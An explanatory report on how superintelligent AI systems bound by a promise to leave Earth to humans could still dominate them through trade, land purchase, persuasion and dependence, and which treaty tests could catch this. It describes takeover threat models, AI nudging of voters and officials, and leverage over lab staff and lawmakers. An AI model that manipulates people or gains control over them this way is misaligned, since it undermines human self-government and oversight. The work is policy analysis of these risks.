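# How AI systems could dominate a reserved Earth through trade, persuasion and purchase, and whether a treaty could prevent it

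## What a promise to leave Earth to humans covers

A reserved Earth is a hypothetical arrangement in which AI systems far more capable than people leave the planet to humans and carry on their own business elsewhere in the solar system or beyond. Writers on the future of AI have proposed versions of this since at least the early 1990s, usually as a compromise. The AI systems would get nearly everything beyond Earth, and there is so much of it that nobody would need to fight over it.

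In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagined regions of Earth whose inhabitants had agreed never to sell property to non-humans. Suppose a couple in such a region has a child with a disease that no human doctor can treat. AI systems outside the boundary have a cure and will trade it for a few hectares of land. The law forbids the sale, so the parents and others like them campaign successfully to change it. The AI systems now own land inside the boundary, and they can lease it back to the people who live there, on conditions, without ever placing a machine on it. Tegmark mentions both the ill child and the political campaign as ways around such a ban.

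Whether AI systems can own property on Earth from outside without breaking their promise depends on what they promised. The reserve is the territory set aside for humans, meaning Earth or most of it. A territorial promise commits AI systems not to enter, seize or claim the reserve, but does not restrict their influence inside it. The outside economy is everything those systems produce, own and trade outside the reserve. Encroachment is any gain of control over people or resources in the reserve that does not break the territorial promise. Many writers who discuss such arrangements have in mind superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly all fields.

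### Moravec's scheme

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out one of the most detailed early designs in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected robots with the general competence of humans between 2030 and 2040. Robot companies would then do all the productive work, and human voters would tax them to fund a pension whose qualifying age fell step by step towards birth. The companies could own property and make contracts, as companies can now, but they would have no vote and no right to go on existing. Humans would build corporate law into the companies' motives, much like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, along with clauses obliging law-abiding companies to act together against any that broke the law.

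In this scheme, companies leave Earth because voters tax large and dangerous facilities heavily, while competition for human customers drives every company into ever larger research projects. An asteroid offers raw material, constant sunlight and room for risky work. A company would send a small seed colony there, let it grow into a research division, and exchange product designs and market news with it.

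People leave for a different reason, which is that Moravec would let those who stay perfect their biology only within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants to go further, for instance by becoming a machine, must give up legal standing as a human, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom once there.

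In Moravec's scheme, taxes and built-in motives keep the machines off Earth, and the machines promise nothing. Moravec admitted that the motives would weaken with distance. If a space division's parent company failed, the division would go on redesigning itself with no human voters to direct it, and the laws it had inherited would matter less and less.

He also expected influence to flow back to Earth. Companies competing for customers would model human minds in detail and "manipulate them with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". This influence would come from ordinary selling by companies much cleverer than their customers, without any intent to conquer. It would work about as well from an asteroid as from Earth.

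The voters' power is also limited. Moravec expected people to live in small communities, which he called tribes, each drawing its income from companies that operate worldwide. A tribe that taxes too heavily drives the companies away and loses its revenue, so tribes learn to ask for less. Humans punish companies that misbehave, if necessary with force bought from other companies. The people of this reserve therefore vote on companies that supply their income, their police and, if Moravec is right about the nudging, some of their opinions. He spent only two sentences on the nudging, and the rest of his essay describes life on Earth as a long and pleasant retirement.

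### The price of sparing Earth

The usual reason given for why AI systems would agree to stay out is that Earth is small compared with the rest of the universe. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post that proposes walling off Earth or the solar system for humans forever, estimates that the reachable universe could hold a septillion (10^24) star systems. In that proposal, humans have kept control of AI and make the promise themselves. They guarantee themselves a home first so that they can think about what to do with the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives.

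Sunlight gives a more exact price. An AI civilisation hungry for energy might surround the Sun with collectors, which futurists call a Dyson sphere, and it would have to leave a gap for Earth. Earth intercepts light over a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At Earth's distance d the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore R²/4d². With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the share comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. (This is a floor. The sum treats the Sun as a point, and a gap in a real shell would have to be wider and keep pace with Earth's orbit.)

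Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, uses this same figure to argue against the comforting conclusion. He applies it to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77.18, and Arnault does not send strangers $77.18 merely because he would never miss it. Offering him something in exchange helps only if he wants it and cannot get it for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage, the economic principle that unequal partners can both gain from trade, is therefore not enough by itself to protect Earth.

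Nate Soares makes a related argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI system with no interest in humans can use the living matter on Earth as well as the Sun. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked for numbers. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of human societies' resources is about $100 a year for the whole species, and he pointed out that they would happily spend more than that on many things they barely care about. With so little to gain, even a faint regard for humans or a faint dislike of them would be enough to decide whether they survived. Carl Shulman, another commenter, agreed. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, largely because AI systems at war with one another would be in a hurry.

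Yudkowsky and Christiano agree more than they appear to. Both think that whether AI systems would leave Earth to humans depends on the systems' motives, and very little on the size of the solar system. They disagree about how likely AI systems are to care even slightly about humans, and nobody has good evidence on that.

An AI system that spares Earth because it cares about humans a little may well also have preferences about how they live. Soares observed that people preserving a natural environment might change it deeply, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful. It compares slightly friendly AI systems with humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and can keep it alive and well using few resources and at no risk. It forecasts that humans will live comfortably for a very long time but never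 get more than a sliver of the universe's resources. One commenter thought this balance was too delicate to last, because humans would die out if the AI systems valued them slightly less and would share real power if valued slightly more.

The rest of this report assumes that AI systems have promised, for whatever reason, to leave Earth to humans, and that they keep the promise. The promise must also cover the sunlight Earth receives, because a shell of solar collectors around the Sun could freeze Earth without any machine entering its territory.

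### What AI systems would still want from Earth

Minerals and energy are the weakest candidates. Once the outside economy has its own mines and factories in space, it can get minerals from asteroids and energy from sunlight without lifting anything off a planet. The exception is the early years, when most of the machines' industry is still on or near Earth.

The possibility that AI systems would want sites on Earth is harder to dismiss. In Tegmark's scenario, land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy, though his machines live on Earth, which explains much of the demand. Christiano allowed that an AI system might have a preference about this planet in particular, such as wanting to turn it into one giant data centre.

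Opinions differ most about human work. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, contrasted his view with that of Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who expect AI systems to go on hiring people, for example to maintain data centres. Assadi assumes that AI systems may hire nobody, and that humans live entirely on what they own. Moravec's companies have no use for human labour either, but they badly need human customers, whose spending pays the companies' taxes, and they compete for those customers' attention.

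Legal approval matters to any AI system that holds assets under human law. Assadi would let AI systems own shares, bonds and land, which would give them a stake in every court ruling and tax vote that affects those assets. AI systems would also need human consent to loosen the promise honestly.

However rich the AI systems grow, they will still want protection from new rivals. Soares pointed out that a humanity that has built one superintelligence can build another, which might become a rival to the first. An AI system not bound by a promise could deal with that threat by invading. Shulman thought that several superintelligent police for every human would cost next to nothing, but stationing them on Earth would break a territorial promise. AI systems that keep their promise have to get the same security from a distance, by watching what humans build and winning over the people who make the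 laws and run the laboratories. A strict ban on entry leaves influence as their main tool, and they will need it more the more seriously they take the promise.

### The argument that they would want almost nothing

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, another forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that all these wants would dwindle. In its scenario, value that flows into an economy of superintelligent machines does not return to human markets in any form people recognise. The machines' dealings soon become too complex for humans to follow and too fast for them to join. The machines come to want things for which humans have no use, and the post gives these silly names such as "hyperwaffles" because nobody today could say what they would be. With less and less to exchange, the two sides settle into separate economies. Humans return to farming, crafts,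 care and art, and their distant descendants might feel that superintelligence had never really happened. On this view, the danger is forcing the two economies together, which would leave human infrastructure dependent on machines that would prefer to stay separate.

The support for this is mostly analogy to black holes and isolated ecosystems, and readers challenged its weak points. One asked why humans should survive the period when a young superintelligence is still working out what it needs, since it might block out the Sun for a year or ten to gain computing power. The writer conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous. Another reader noted that Earth's resources are the easiest to get for anyone starting there. The writer answered that Earth has only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass-energy and would only have to be slightly harder to take apart than the rest for humans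 to gain time. The writer also accepted that the model fails if the machines face early shortages, if humans hold something irreplaceable, or if the machines' goals require the same things that humans value.

A kept territorial promise disposes of some of these worries by assumption. It does nothing about the concessions that came next. A reader asked whether separated machines would leave every disease uncured and never monitor human progress. The writer replied that they could hand over cures at almost no cost and would have good reason to solve a human crisis now and then, as insurance against desperate behaviour. They would probably keep watch on Earth, and they would want an understanding that humans build no competing superintelligence. Machines that did all this would be Earth's emergency doctor, its observer and its treaty partner. The post makes a fair case that trade in bulk goods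 would shrink, but influence takes very little material, and nothing in the argument shows it shrinking too. (The post also puts some of its machines in deep-ocean installations. Those are on Earth, and a drafter would have to decide whether the seabed belongs to the reserve.)

### Coexistence through property

Tegmark's scenario relies on law, whereas the separation argument relies on distance. Superintelligent machines stay on Earth in their own zones. Humans, machines and hybrids share mixed zones, and human-only zones exclude any machine with human-level intelligence or above. The machines have agreed on a single rule, which is to protect private property, including that of humans. They are richer than the humans by a far greater factor than Bill Gates is richer than a beggar. People in the human-only zones still live better than most people do today, because their economy has little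 to do with that of the machines. Land in the mixed zones is astronomically expensive, and most landowners have sold a small part of theirs in return for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants for ever.

The one-line summary in Conn (2017), *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, attributes the peace to property rights. Tegmark was less sure, and asked why machines that need nothing from humans should respect what humans own, and why a balance among several superintelligences should last for thousands of years. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers an answer to the first question. He argues that the other 49 American states could take Alaska's non-federal wealth, about $1 trillion, but do not, mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next. AI systems that took humans' property would have the same worry about each other. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected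 that AI systems could protect only the property of owners who are useful, which would exclude humans. Assadi replied that every AI system may be obsolete one day and so has a reason to protect owners who no longer work.

Assadi's argument assumes a world of many AI systems, each expecting others to overtake it. Assadi accepts that a single dominant system would have no such fear. Even if the argument holds, it only gives AI systems a reason not to steal the reserve. They could still buy it, because secure property rights leave owners free to sell. Tegmark expected machines with superhuman powers of persuasion to obtain much of the land this way, by talking people into exchanging it for a life of luxury.

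### Four channels

Encroachment can run through four channels: trade, purchase, persuasion and dependence.

Trade is the exchange of goods and services across the boundary. It becomes a channel for domination when one side can dictate the terms of trade, meaning how much the other side must give for each unit of what it gets. If a town trades handmade furniture for medicines that only the outside economy makes, the suppliers can demand twice as much furniture next year.

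Purchase means buying things that give the buyer control, such as land, companies or consent. One example is the landowner in a mixed zone who gives up a field for a perpetual income. Such a sale may be a good bargain for the seller, but it leaves neighbours who never agreed to it living beside a different owner.

Persuasion means changing what people believe or want so that they make the decisions the outside systems prefer. Moravec's companies do this whenever they steer a customer with a well-placed cue. The same skill would work on a voter or a minister.

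Dependence is reliance on a supply that the supplier can stop with little loss to itself and the user can replace only slowly or at great expense. Moravec's tribes are dependent in this sense because a company that leaves loses one small market, while the tribe loses its income. Dependence can develop without anyone planning it. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over institutions because the institutions no longer need them to function.

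Unless the reserve is sealed off completely, blocking one means of AI influence tends to shift that influence to another. Selling the land was already banned when the parents of the sick child came to depend on AI for a cure that nobody else could make. They helped persuade their neighbours to change the law, and the land changed hands only after that.

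## Choosing a test for domination without entry

In Tegmark's example, the AI systems bought land without breaking any promise about entry. Anyone who thinks they still did something wrong has to decide what the promise should forbid besides entry.

Lawyers, philosophers and diplomats have long judged when a strong party has gone too far with a weak one, and most of their answers fall under five tests. The tests are whether the strong party entered the weak party's territory, whether it used coercion, whether the weak party gave informed consent, whether the strong party holds power that nobody controls, and whether the weak party ends up with too little.

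A hypothetical offer helps to compare these tests. An AI company based outside the reserve offers a province free medicine for all its residents. In return, it asks for a 99-year lease on a stretch of desert and one of the nine seats on the province's planning board. The company makes no threats and will send no machines.

### Entry

The main advantage of a ban on entry is that people can check it, because a machine is either on the ground or it isn't. States have made similar promises about each other's territory, and their history shows that a state can keep such a promise and still have a great deal of control over the other.

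In 1898 Germany and Britain each took a 99-year lease on Chinese coastal land, while China formally remained sovereign. John Hay, the US Secretary of State, worried that the foreign powers would divide the country and shut out American traders. On 6 September 1899, without consulting China, he sent them the first of his Open Door notes. He asked each power to treat all nations' merchants equally on tariffs, harbour dues and railway charges within its own sphere of influence. In July 1900, again without consulting China, he sent a second note that added respect for China's territory and administration.

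Nine states, this time including China, wrote these ideas into the Nine-Power Treaty, signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. The foreign powers agreed to respect China's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity. They kept their access to its markets and promised one another equal opportunity there. China's delegates also wanted control of their country's tariffs and an end to foreigners' immunity from Chinese courts, but they won neither at Washington. China regained control of its tariffs around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up the immunity only in 1943.

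Japan wrecked the treaty by invading Manchuria in 1931 and much of the rest of China from 1937. A drafter who assumes the territorial promise will be kept can set that failure aside, but the treaty had another weakness. Its commercial clauses protected the foreigners from each other, so a power could comply fully and still trade at tariffs that China had not been free to set. An open-door clause among AI companies would have the same gap, because it would stop one company from closing a province's market to the others but would not restrict terms that suited all the companies equally.

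Historians call control of this sort "informal empire". In *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, Gallagher and Robinson (1953) argued that Britain had such an empire alongside its colonies, made up of places it controlled through trade, loans and diplomatic pressure without governing them. They wrote that "refusals to annex are no proof of reluctance to control", rejecting earlier writers' view that Britain's reluctance to acquire colonies in the mid-nineteenth century showed a loss of interest in empire. By 1880 British investors had built up about £1.2 billion in credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire.

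Their South African example shows most clearly why the entry test fails. Between 1852 and 1877 Britain did not formally control the Boer republics of the interior. It had annexed coastal Natal in 1843, and during the 1860s it repeatedly kept the Boers out of two bays that would have given them a route to the Indian Ocean. The republics had to use British ports, and Britain dominated them from outside their borders. Earth would be in much the same position if AI systems held everything beyond it.

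In Latin America, British control took less and less effort. Gallagher and Robinson found that once a country's economy depended on foreign trade, the classes who had grown rich on that trade usually worked in local politics to protect it, so Britain had little reason to intervene.

Other historians have resisted the idea of informal empire. According to Attard's *Informal Empire*, the term has always been contentious, and the central issue was whether historians of empire would accept a new concept of empire. The worry is that if loans, trade and influence are enough to make an empire, nearly every rich country has one over its poorer trading partners, and the word no longer distinguishes empires from other rich countries. Gallagher and Robinson invited this complaint by insisting that formal and informal empire differed only in degree.

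But they also recorded failures, which show the limits of the concept. In their account, British business turned the cotton-growing American South into a colonial economy and hoped to do the same with the Midwest. The industrial parts of the United States wanted tariffs and won them over the objections of the regions that depended on British trade. Britain had invested heavily in both Argentina and the United States, but in the United States it faced a government strong enough to refuse its demands and enforce the refusal. A treaty drafter can use that difference without settling what "empire" means.

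### Coercion

Robert Nozick published an analysis of coercion in 1969 that most later philosophers have either adopted or argued with. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q out of doing something when P, aiming to stop Q, tells Q that P will respond with a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it, and Q believes this and holds back partly to avoid the consequence.

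Most writers in this tradition add that threats coerce and offers don't. The difference depends on a baseline, which is how things would have gone for Q without the proposal. If Q refuses, a threat leaves Q worse off than the baseline, and an offer does not. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it may be an offer from a drug company, because the patient was already ill.

By this standard the desert lease is an offer, because if the province refuses, its residents still have whatever medicine they had before. A ban on coercion would therefore allow the lease and most other trade, which is the ban's main attraction.

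The main difficulty is choosing the baseline against which to judge a proposal. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to be treated. Nozick used whichever baseline the slave would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose later book on coercion became the standard work, used the moral baseline. In his account, a proposal coerces people if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to accept.

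The free medicine raises the same difficulty some years after the signing. Suppose that by year twenty the province's own drug makers have closed, and the company says it will stop deliveries unless it gets a second seat on the board. Compared with the last twenty years, that is a threat. The company can reply that it never owed anyone free medicine and is only changing its price. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this reply some support. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, reports his point that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer.

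A drafter can settle this dispute in advance by writing the baseline into the promise. For instance, a clause could provide that any supply that has lasted five years counts as owed, so stopping it to win a concession is a threat. The clause would also make suppliers more careful about what they give away.

Two other philosophers tried to show that hard bargaining can itself be coercive. David Zimmerman described an employer who offers a destitute person on an island barely enough to live on. He argued that the offer is coercive if the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats. By that test, an AI company's proposal would be coercive if the company had first bought up the province's drug makers, but not if it had merely found the province in need.

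Joan McGregor cared less about how the need arose. In her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker party has nobody else to deal with, and the stronger party can influence whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm and takes advantage of this. A sole supplier of a life-saving drug would meet the first two conditions as soon as it began trading. McGregor's version suits the reserve better than Nozick's, but a court would have to find a way to tell taking advantage from charging a price.

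Nozick's conditions are also awkward for a treaty because they are met only if the threat works. Under them, a province that defies the company has not been coerced. A promise should forbid making the threat, whether or not the province gives in.

No correction to the baseline helps when the company makes no proposal. Board members may defer to a delegate who has been right about everything for thirty years, or the company may manipulate them without making any threat. A kind slave owner who never threatens anyone also passes the coercion test, even though he dominates his slaves.

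### How states have written the rule

The Charter of the Organization of American States, signed in Bogotá in 1948, forbids members to use coercive economic or political measures to force the will of another state and gain advantages from it. Members also agreed not to recognise territory or special advantages obtained by force or other coercion. Taken at face value, these rules would prohibit the demand for a second board seat. However, the Charter does not define "coercive", so the argument about baselines would start again.

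The International Court of Justice had a chance to draw the line in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. It also complained of economic pressure. The United States had ended its aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and imposed a full trade embargo in 1985.

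The judges applied the customary rule against intervention, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The rule covers matters a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system and its foreign policy. Intervention in those matters is unlawful when it uses coercion, which the judges called the very essence of the wrong. They found that support for the contras clearly broke the rule, but did not find that the aid cut, the quota cut or the embargo did.

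The International Court of Justice reasoned that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless it has bound itself to continue. The Court did not rule that economic pressure is always lawful. It found that the United States embargo on Nicaragua breached a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956. It could not apply the Charter of the Organization of American States, including its clause on economic coercion, because the United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties.

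The embargo therefore broke a specific commercial promise but not the general rule against coercion. Since the general rule did not protect Nicaragua's trade, a drafter who wants to stop AI systems from withholding medicine as leverage should write a duty to keep supplying it, with a notice period.

### Informed consent

The idea of informed consent comes mainly from medicine. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg made voluntary consent the first rule for experiments on people. Medical ethics later specified that the person must be competent to decide, must receive and understand the relevant facts, and must choose freely. As a test for AI deals, informed consent would rule out lies and hidden clauses, which a ban on threats alone would not. It would also leave people free to make bargains that outsiders think foolish.

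Many nineteenth-century treaties would fail this test. Gallagher and Robinson mention hundreds of anti-slavery agreements that African chiefs signed with crosses and that helped Britain extend its trade. They also describe Britain's 1810 trade treaty with the Portuguese royal family, whom the British navy had carried to Brazil, out of Napoleon's reach. The treaty set a lower tariff in Brazil on British goods than on Portuguese goods, and its terms were to be "perpetual and immutable". The Portuguese rulers could read what they signed, but they were in no position to bargain.

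Understanding is the hardest condition to meet when a province deals with a superintelligence. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political theory has always assumed that those who govern and those they govern are roughly equal in mental ability. Citizens can give or refuse their agreement only if they can follow the reasons put to them. If the gap in ability is large enough, even an honest explanation may be too hard for anyone on the planning board to follow.

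People do consent to things they can't understand. Most patients know little about pharmacology and judge a doctor by results. Rost finds a similar idea in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need to judge its record but not understand its reasoning. Judging by record works well for the medicine, since residents can see whether patients recover, but badly for the lease, because nobody has a record of what a superintelligence does with 99 years of rights over a desert.

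Consent also binds people who never gave it. If the province hired the best advisers, published every clause and held a referendum in which 90% of voters said yes, its consent would be as good as consent gets. But sixty years later most of those voters would be dead, and their grandchildren would be under the company's power, because they would depend on it and have no way out of the lease. So consent can't be the whole test, although a promise that didn't require consent would permit a good deal of trickery.

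### Uncontrolled power

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which treats domination as the opposite of freedom, has spent several decades developing a test that counts both the kindly slave owner's power and the grandchildren's predicament as domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes his 1996 definition, under which someone dominates another person to the extent that the first has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. In 1997 he replaced "with impunity and at will" with "on an arbitrary basis".

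The important word is "capacity". Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, show why with the examples of a slave who has a gentle master and a nineteenth-century wife who has a gentle husband. Either may go years without interference, but only while the master or husband stays well disposed, so in effect they act with his permission. As a rough check, Lovett and Pettit suggest asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference caused by the other's power to interfere.

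This fits the planning board well. In twenty years of supplying free medicine, the company may never have mentioned stopping, yet eight board members may still think about their patients whenever its delegate speaks.

A drafter who uses this definition needs to state in the promise that withdrawing an essential supply counts as interference. Lovett and Pettit's examples of interference are physical prevention, penalties, threats and deception. They also say that someone might defer to another person for a different reason, such as that person having the deciding vote on a pay rise. Free medicine looks much like the pay rise, so without that statement the company can argue that the board's deference has nothing to do with domination.

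### When capacity alone is enough

The larger difficulty is that a superintelligence has the capacity to interfere in almost everything, however it behaves. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) accepts this and argues that we therefore have strong reason not to build a superintelligence. Sparrow starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. He replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind. Even a superintelligence that never wanted to harm anyone would have the power to do so, and people would live at its mercy. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

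If Sparrow is right, every promise in this field fails the test, including the promise to stay off Earth. AI systems that keep that promise are restraining themselves, and Lovett and Pettit agree that self-restraint does not remove domination. The test would then give the same result for a careful promise as for no promise. Philosophers call the general problem "cheap domination", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes as theorising domination in a way that makes it an unavoidable part of social life. Nobody can sensibly complain of domination if it is everywhere. The historians who thought "informal empire" too broad had much the same worry.

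Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, responds by applying Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in anything, and humans could not overthrow him either, so anyone whom Sparrow convinces should hope that God does not exist, yet many people hope that he does. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation. A superintelligence that could stop this seems better than one that couldn't. He argues that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to interfere for the right reasons, much as we accept parents' power over children.

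Luck's examples make it doubtful that all domination is bad. But they are not much help to someone drafting a promise, because they depend entirely on the dominator having the right reasons. Luck is not especially confident that a superintelligence would have them.

### Replies that look to checks

A more practical reply starts from the word "uncontrolled" in Lovett and Pettit's definition, which implies that power does not dominate if somebody else reliably controls it. Republicans disagree about who must control it, and candidates include the person affected, their allies and the law. States have enormous power over individuals, but Lovett and Pettit think citizens can control it by voting, going to court and, as a last resort, resisting together.

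Lovett and Pettit make an argument about humans that bears on whether AI systems could serve as allies of this kind, each guarding people against the others. They were answering Thomas Simpson, who had argued that if unorganised citizens can control a state, then any group of people who might gang up on you already dominates you. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her together. They argue that random pairs of neighbours do not dominate her, even if both would like to attack. Each would have to know that the other was willing, and they would need an obvious plan for acting together. Without both, they have only the potential to acquire power over her.

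AI systems would probably find those conditions easy to meet, since they could exchange messages and work out a joint plan very quickly. Lovett and Pettit concede that when a slave is surrounded by only a few masters, the masters may be so nearly able to act together that the slave has reason to fear them all. A handful of AI companies supplying one province would be in that position. Rivalry between them is useful, but a drafter should count it as a check only where something prevents them from acting together.

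Rost is more pessimistic about checks in general. He assessed a hypothetical superintelligence with limited authority to govern on legitimacy, accountability, correction, non-domination, scope and resilience, and found structural failures in four of the six. He thought better institutions could probably handle the failures in scope and resilience, but that the other two, including domination, needed new theory. He also found that checks which are independent among humans start to fail together when the gap in ability is very large, because they all rely on the same human capacity for oversight. For example, a court, an auditor and a legislature would all fail as safeguards if none of them could understand the accounts.

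A drafter can borrow the requirement in Rost's scheme that an override must not call for abilities greater than those of the people who hold it. For example, a board can use a power to remove the company's delegate by a simple vote, but not one that requires it to first prove an error in the company's water model.

This suggests a narrower use of Pettit's test. No treaty can remove a superintelligence's capacity to overrun the Earth. But if the territorial promise holds, the company's power over the province must come from particular supplies, contracts and offices, which people can limit. Pettit already defines domination in terms of certain choices, and it comes in degrees. So the drafter can list the decisions that matter, such as planning, policing, elections and water, and ask of each one who could stop the company, how quickly, and what they would lose by doing so.

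Sparrow would be right to object that people on such an Earth still live at the machines' mercy. The narrower test doesn't answer that objection, but it lets a treaty drafter distinguish a province that can dismiss the company's delegate from one that can't.

### Guaranteed shares

A drafter could also test only the outcome, regardless of how AI systems get their influence. The promise might guarantee that humans will always own at least 90% of the land in the reserve or hold a majority on every public body. Nobody would have to prove that a threat was made or examine what anyone understood. A guaranteed share would also guard against slow accumulation, in which a thousand leases, each harmless by itself, together cover an area the size of a country.

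A share of what lies inside the reserve is easier to state and defend than a share of all wealth, including the outside economy. A share of all wealth makes no sense at this scale, because a guarantee of even 1% of the Sun's output would be about 22 million times the light Earth gets now.

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the classic objection to fixing shares. He imagines a society with whatever distribution you think fair, in which a million people each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends the season $250,000 richer, and the distribution has changed even though everyone acted freely. To keep the original shares, somebody must keep interfering in what people do with their money. Residents of a reserve who like buying things from AI systems would face this interference constantly. It may be justified, but it restricts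 humans, and a drafter should say so.

Measuring shares can also fail to detect domination. According to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), the main concern in relationships of domination is whether one party's influence over another's choices is legitimate, and the division of benefits matters less. Humans could own all the land in the reserve and hold every board seat, yet make all their decisions on the advice of one outside system. Counting decisions has a further problem, because some matter more than others. A province could make 999 decisions about parking and leave the one about water to the company.

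### The desert lease under each test

The table shows how each test applies to the company's initial offer, and the last column lists changes that would alter the result.

| Test | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Passes, if a promise not to "claim" land refers to sovereignty | Wording that treats a lease as a claim |
| Coercion | Passes, because refusal leaves the province where it was | The company caused the shortage, or later threatens to stop supply |
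| Informed consent | Doubtful; residents can judge the medicine but not 99 years of the lease | A shorter term, independent advice and a right to cancel |
| Uncontrolled power | Passes at first, if courts can enforce the lease and eight members can outvote one | The province loses any other source of medicine |
| Outcome | Passes; residents are healthier and hold eight seats of nine | Similar deals elsewhere push the total past the agreed limit |

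The offer passes four of the five tests on the first day, and most people would probably agree with that result. The result of the uncontrolled power test can change later, without a new demand from the company or another deal, when the last local drug maker shuts. From then on, the board can't vote against the delegate without wondering whether the medicine will keep coming. A seat that eight people can outvote and a gift of medicine are each harmless alone, so a promise applied to each contract separately would allow both.

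A workable promise would probably keep the ban on entry, because it is easy to check, and add a duty to continue essential supplies. For the listed public decisions, it could use a version of Pettit's test under which no AI system may have a say unless the people affected can remove it within a year without losing any supply they cannot replace. Someone would still have to determine which supplies people can replace, and companies would dispute the findings.

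The clause would have the most effect where only one company can make a drug, which is also where a province most wants a deal. The company could still sell the drug or give it away, but it would have to give the province the means to make the drug before it could also take the board seat.

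## Setting the terms of trade

A province that can make its own drug can refuse to buy it at a high price. Many places would have no such alternative, and AI systems could profit greatly from them through ordinary trade, without seeking a seat on any board. Even if each deal were voluntary and honest, the price would determine how the benefit is divided, and a side that can set the price can keep almost all of it.

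### Why unequal partners trade

Comparative advantage explains why trade creates a gain for the two sides to divide. Suppose that in an hour a human can produce either 1 unit of food or 1 design, and an AI system can produce either 100 units of food or 1,000 designs. (An AI system doesn't eat, so food here stands for any routine work. Designs stand for inventions.) The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for each unit of food it produces, while a human gives up only 1.

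Any price between 1 and 10 designs per unit of food therefore benefits both sides. At a price of 4, a human who spends an hour on food and sells it gets 4 designs instead of the 1 they could have made. The AI pays 4 designs for food it would have had to give up 10 designs to produce. The trade leaves the human 3 designs better off and the AI 6, a total gain of 9.

At a price of 1.1, trading still leaves the human better off by a tenth of a design, but the AI gains 8.9, about 99% of the total gain. Comparative advantage guarantees only that some range of prices benefits both sides. Other factors determine where in that range the price falls.

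### What moves the price

The number of buyers probably matters most. A seller with only one possible buyer must accept any offer that is better than no sale. Suppose instead that many independent AI systems want more food than humans can supply, and must grow the rest themselves at a cost of 10 designs a unit. They would bid the price up to nearly 10, and humans would collect nearly all the gain from trade. A small economy can therefore do very well beside a huge one if the buyers compete, and the AI systems' productivity is not what gives humans bad terms.

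The bottom of the price range depends on what humans could make for themselves instead of trading. If people get out of practice and need two hours to make a design, they could make only half a design in the time it takes to produce a unit of food. A single buyer can then push the price of a unit of food down to just above half a design.

Patience also helps a side get better terms. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and every round of delay makes the deal worth less to both. Suppose each round reduces the deal's value by 10% for the humans and 1% for the AI. If the AI makes the first offer, its share of the gain is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 92%. An AI system that expects to last for centuries can wait more easily than a family that needs a medicine this month.

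Information can have a similar effect. If an AI system knows that humans would sell for 1.1 designs, but the humans don't know that it would pay 10, it can offer 1.2 and present the offer as generous.

The AI's ability to copy itself weakens its incentive to trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a system that can run copies in parallel isn't short of time in the way a busy lawyer is. The price range stays at 1 to 10, because each new copy still has to choose between growing food and making designs. Growing a unit of food takes the AI 36 seconds and making a design takes 3.6, so buying food at the lowest price saves it about 32 seconds for each hour of human work. If running another copy costs a dollar an hour, that saving is worth nine-tenths of a cent. Inspecting and shipping the food could easily cost more, and then no price would suit both sides.

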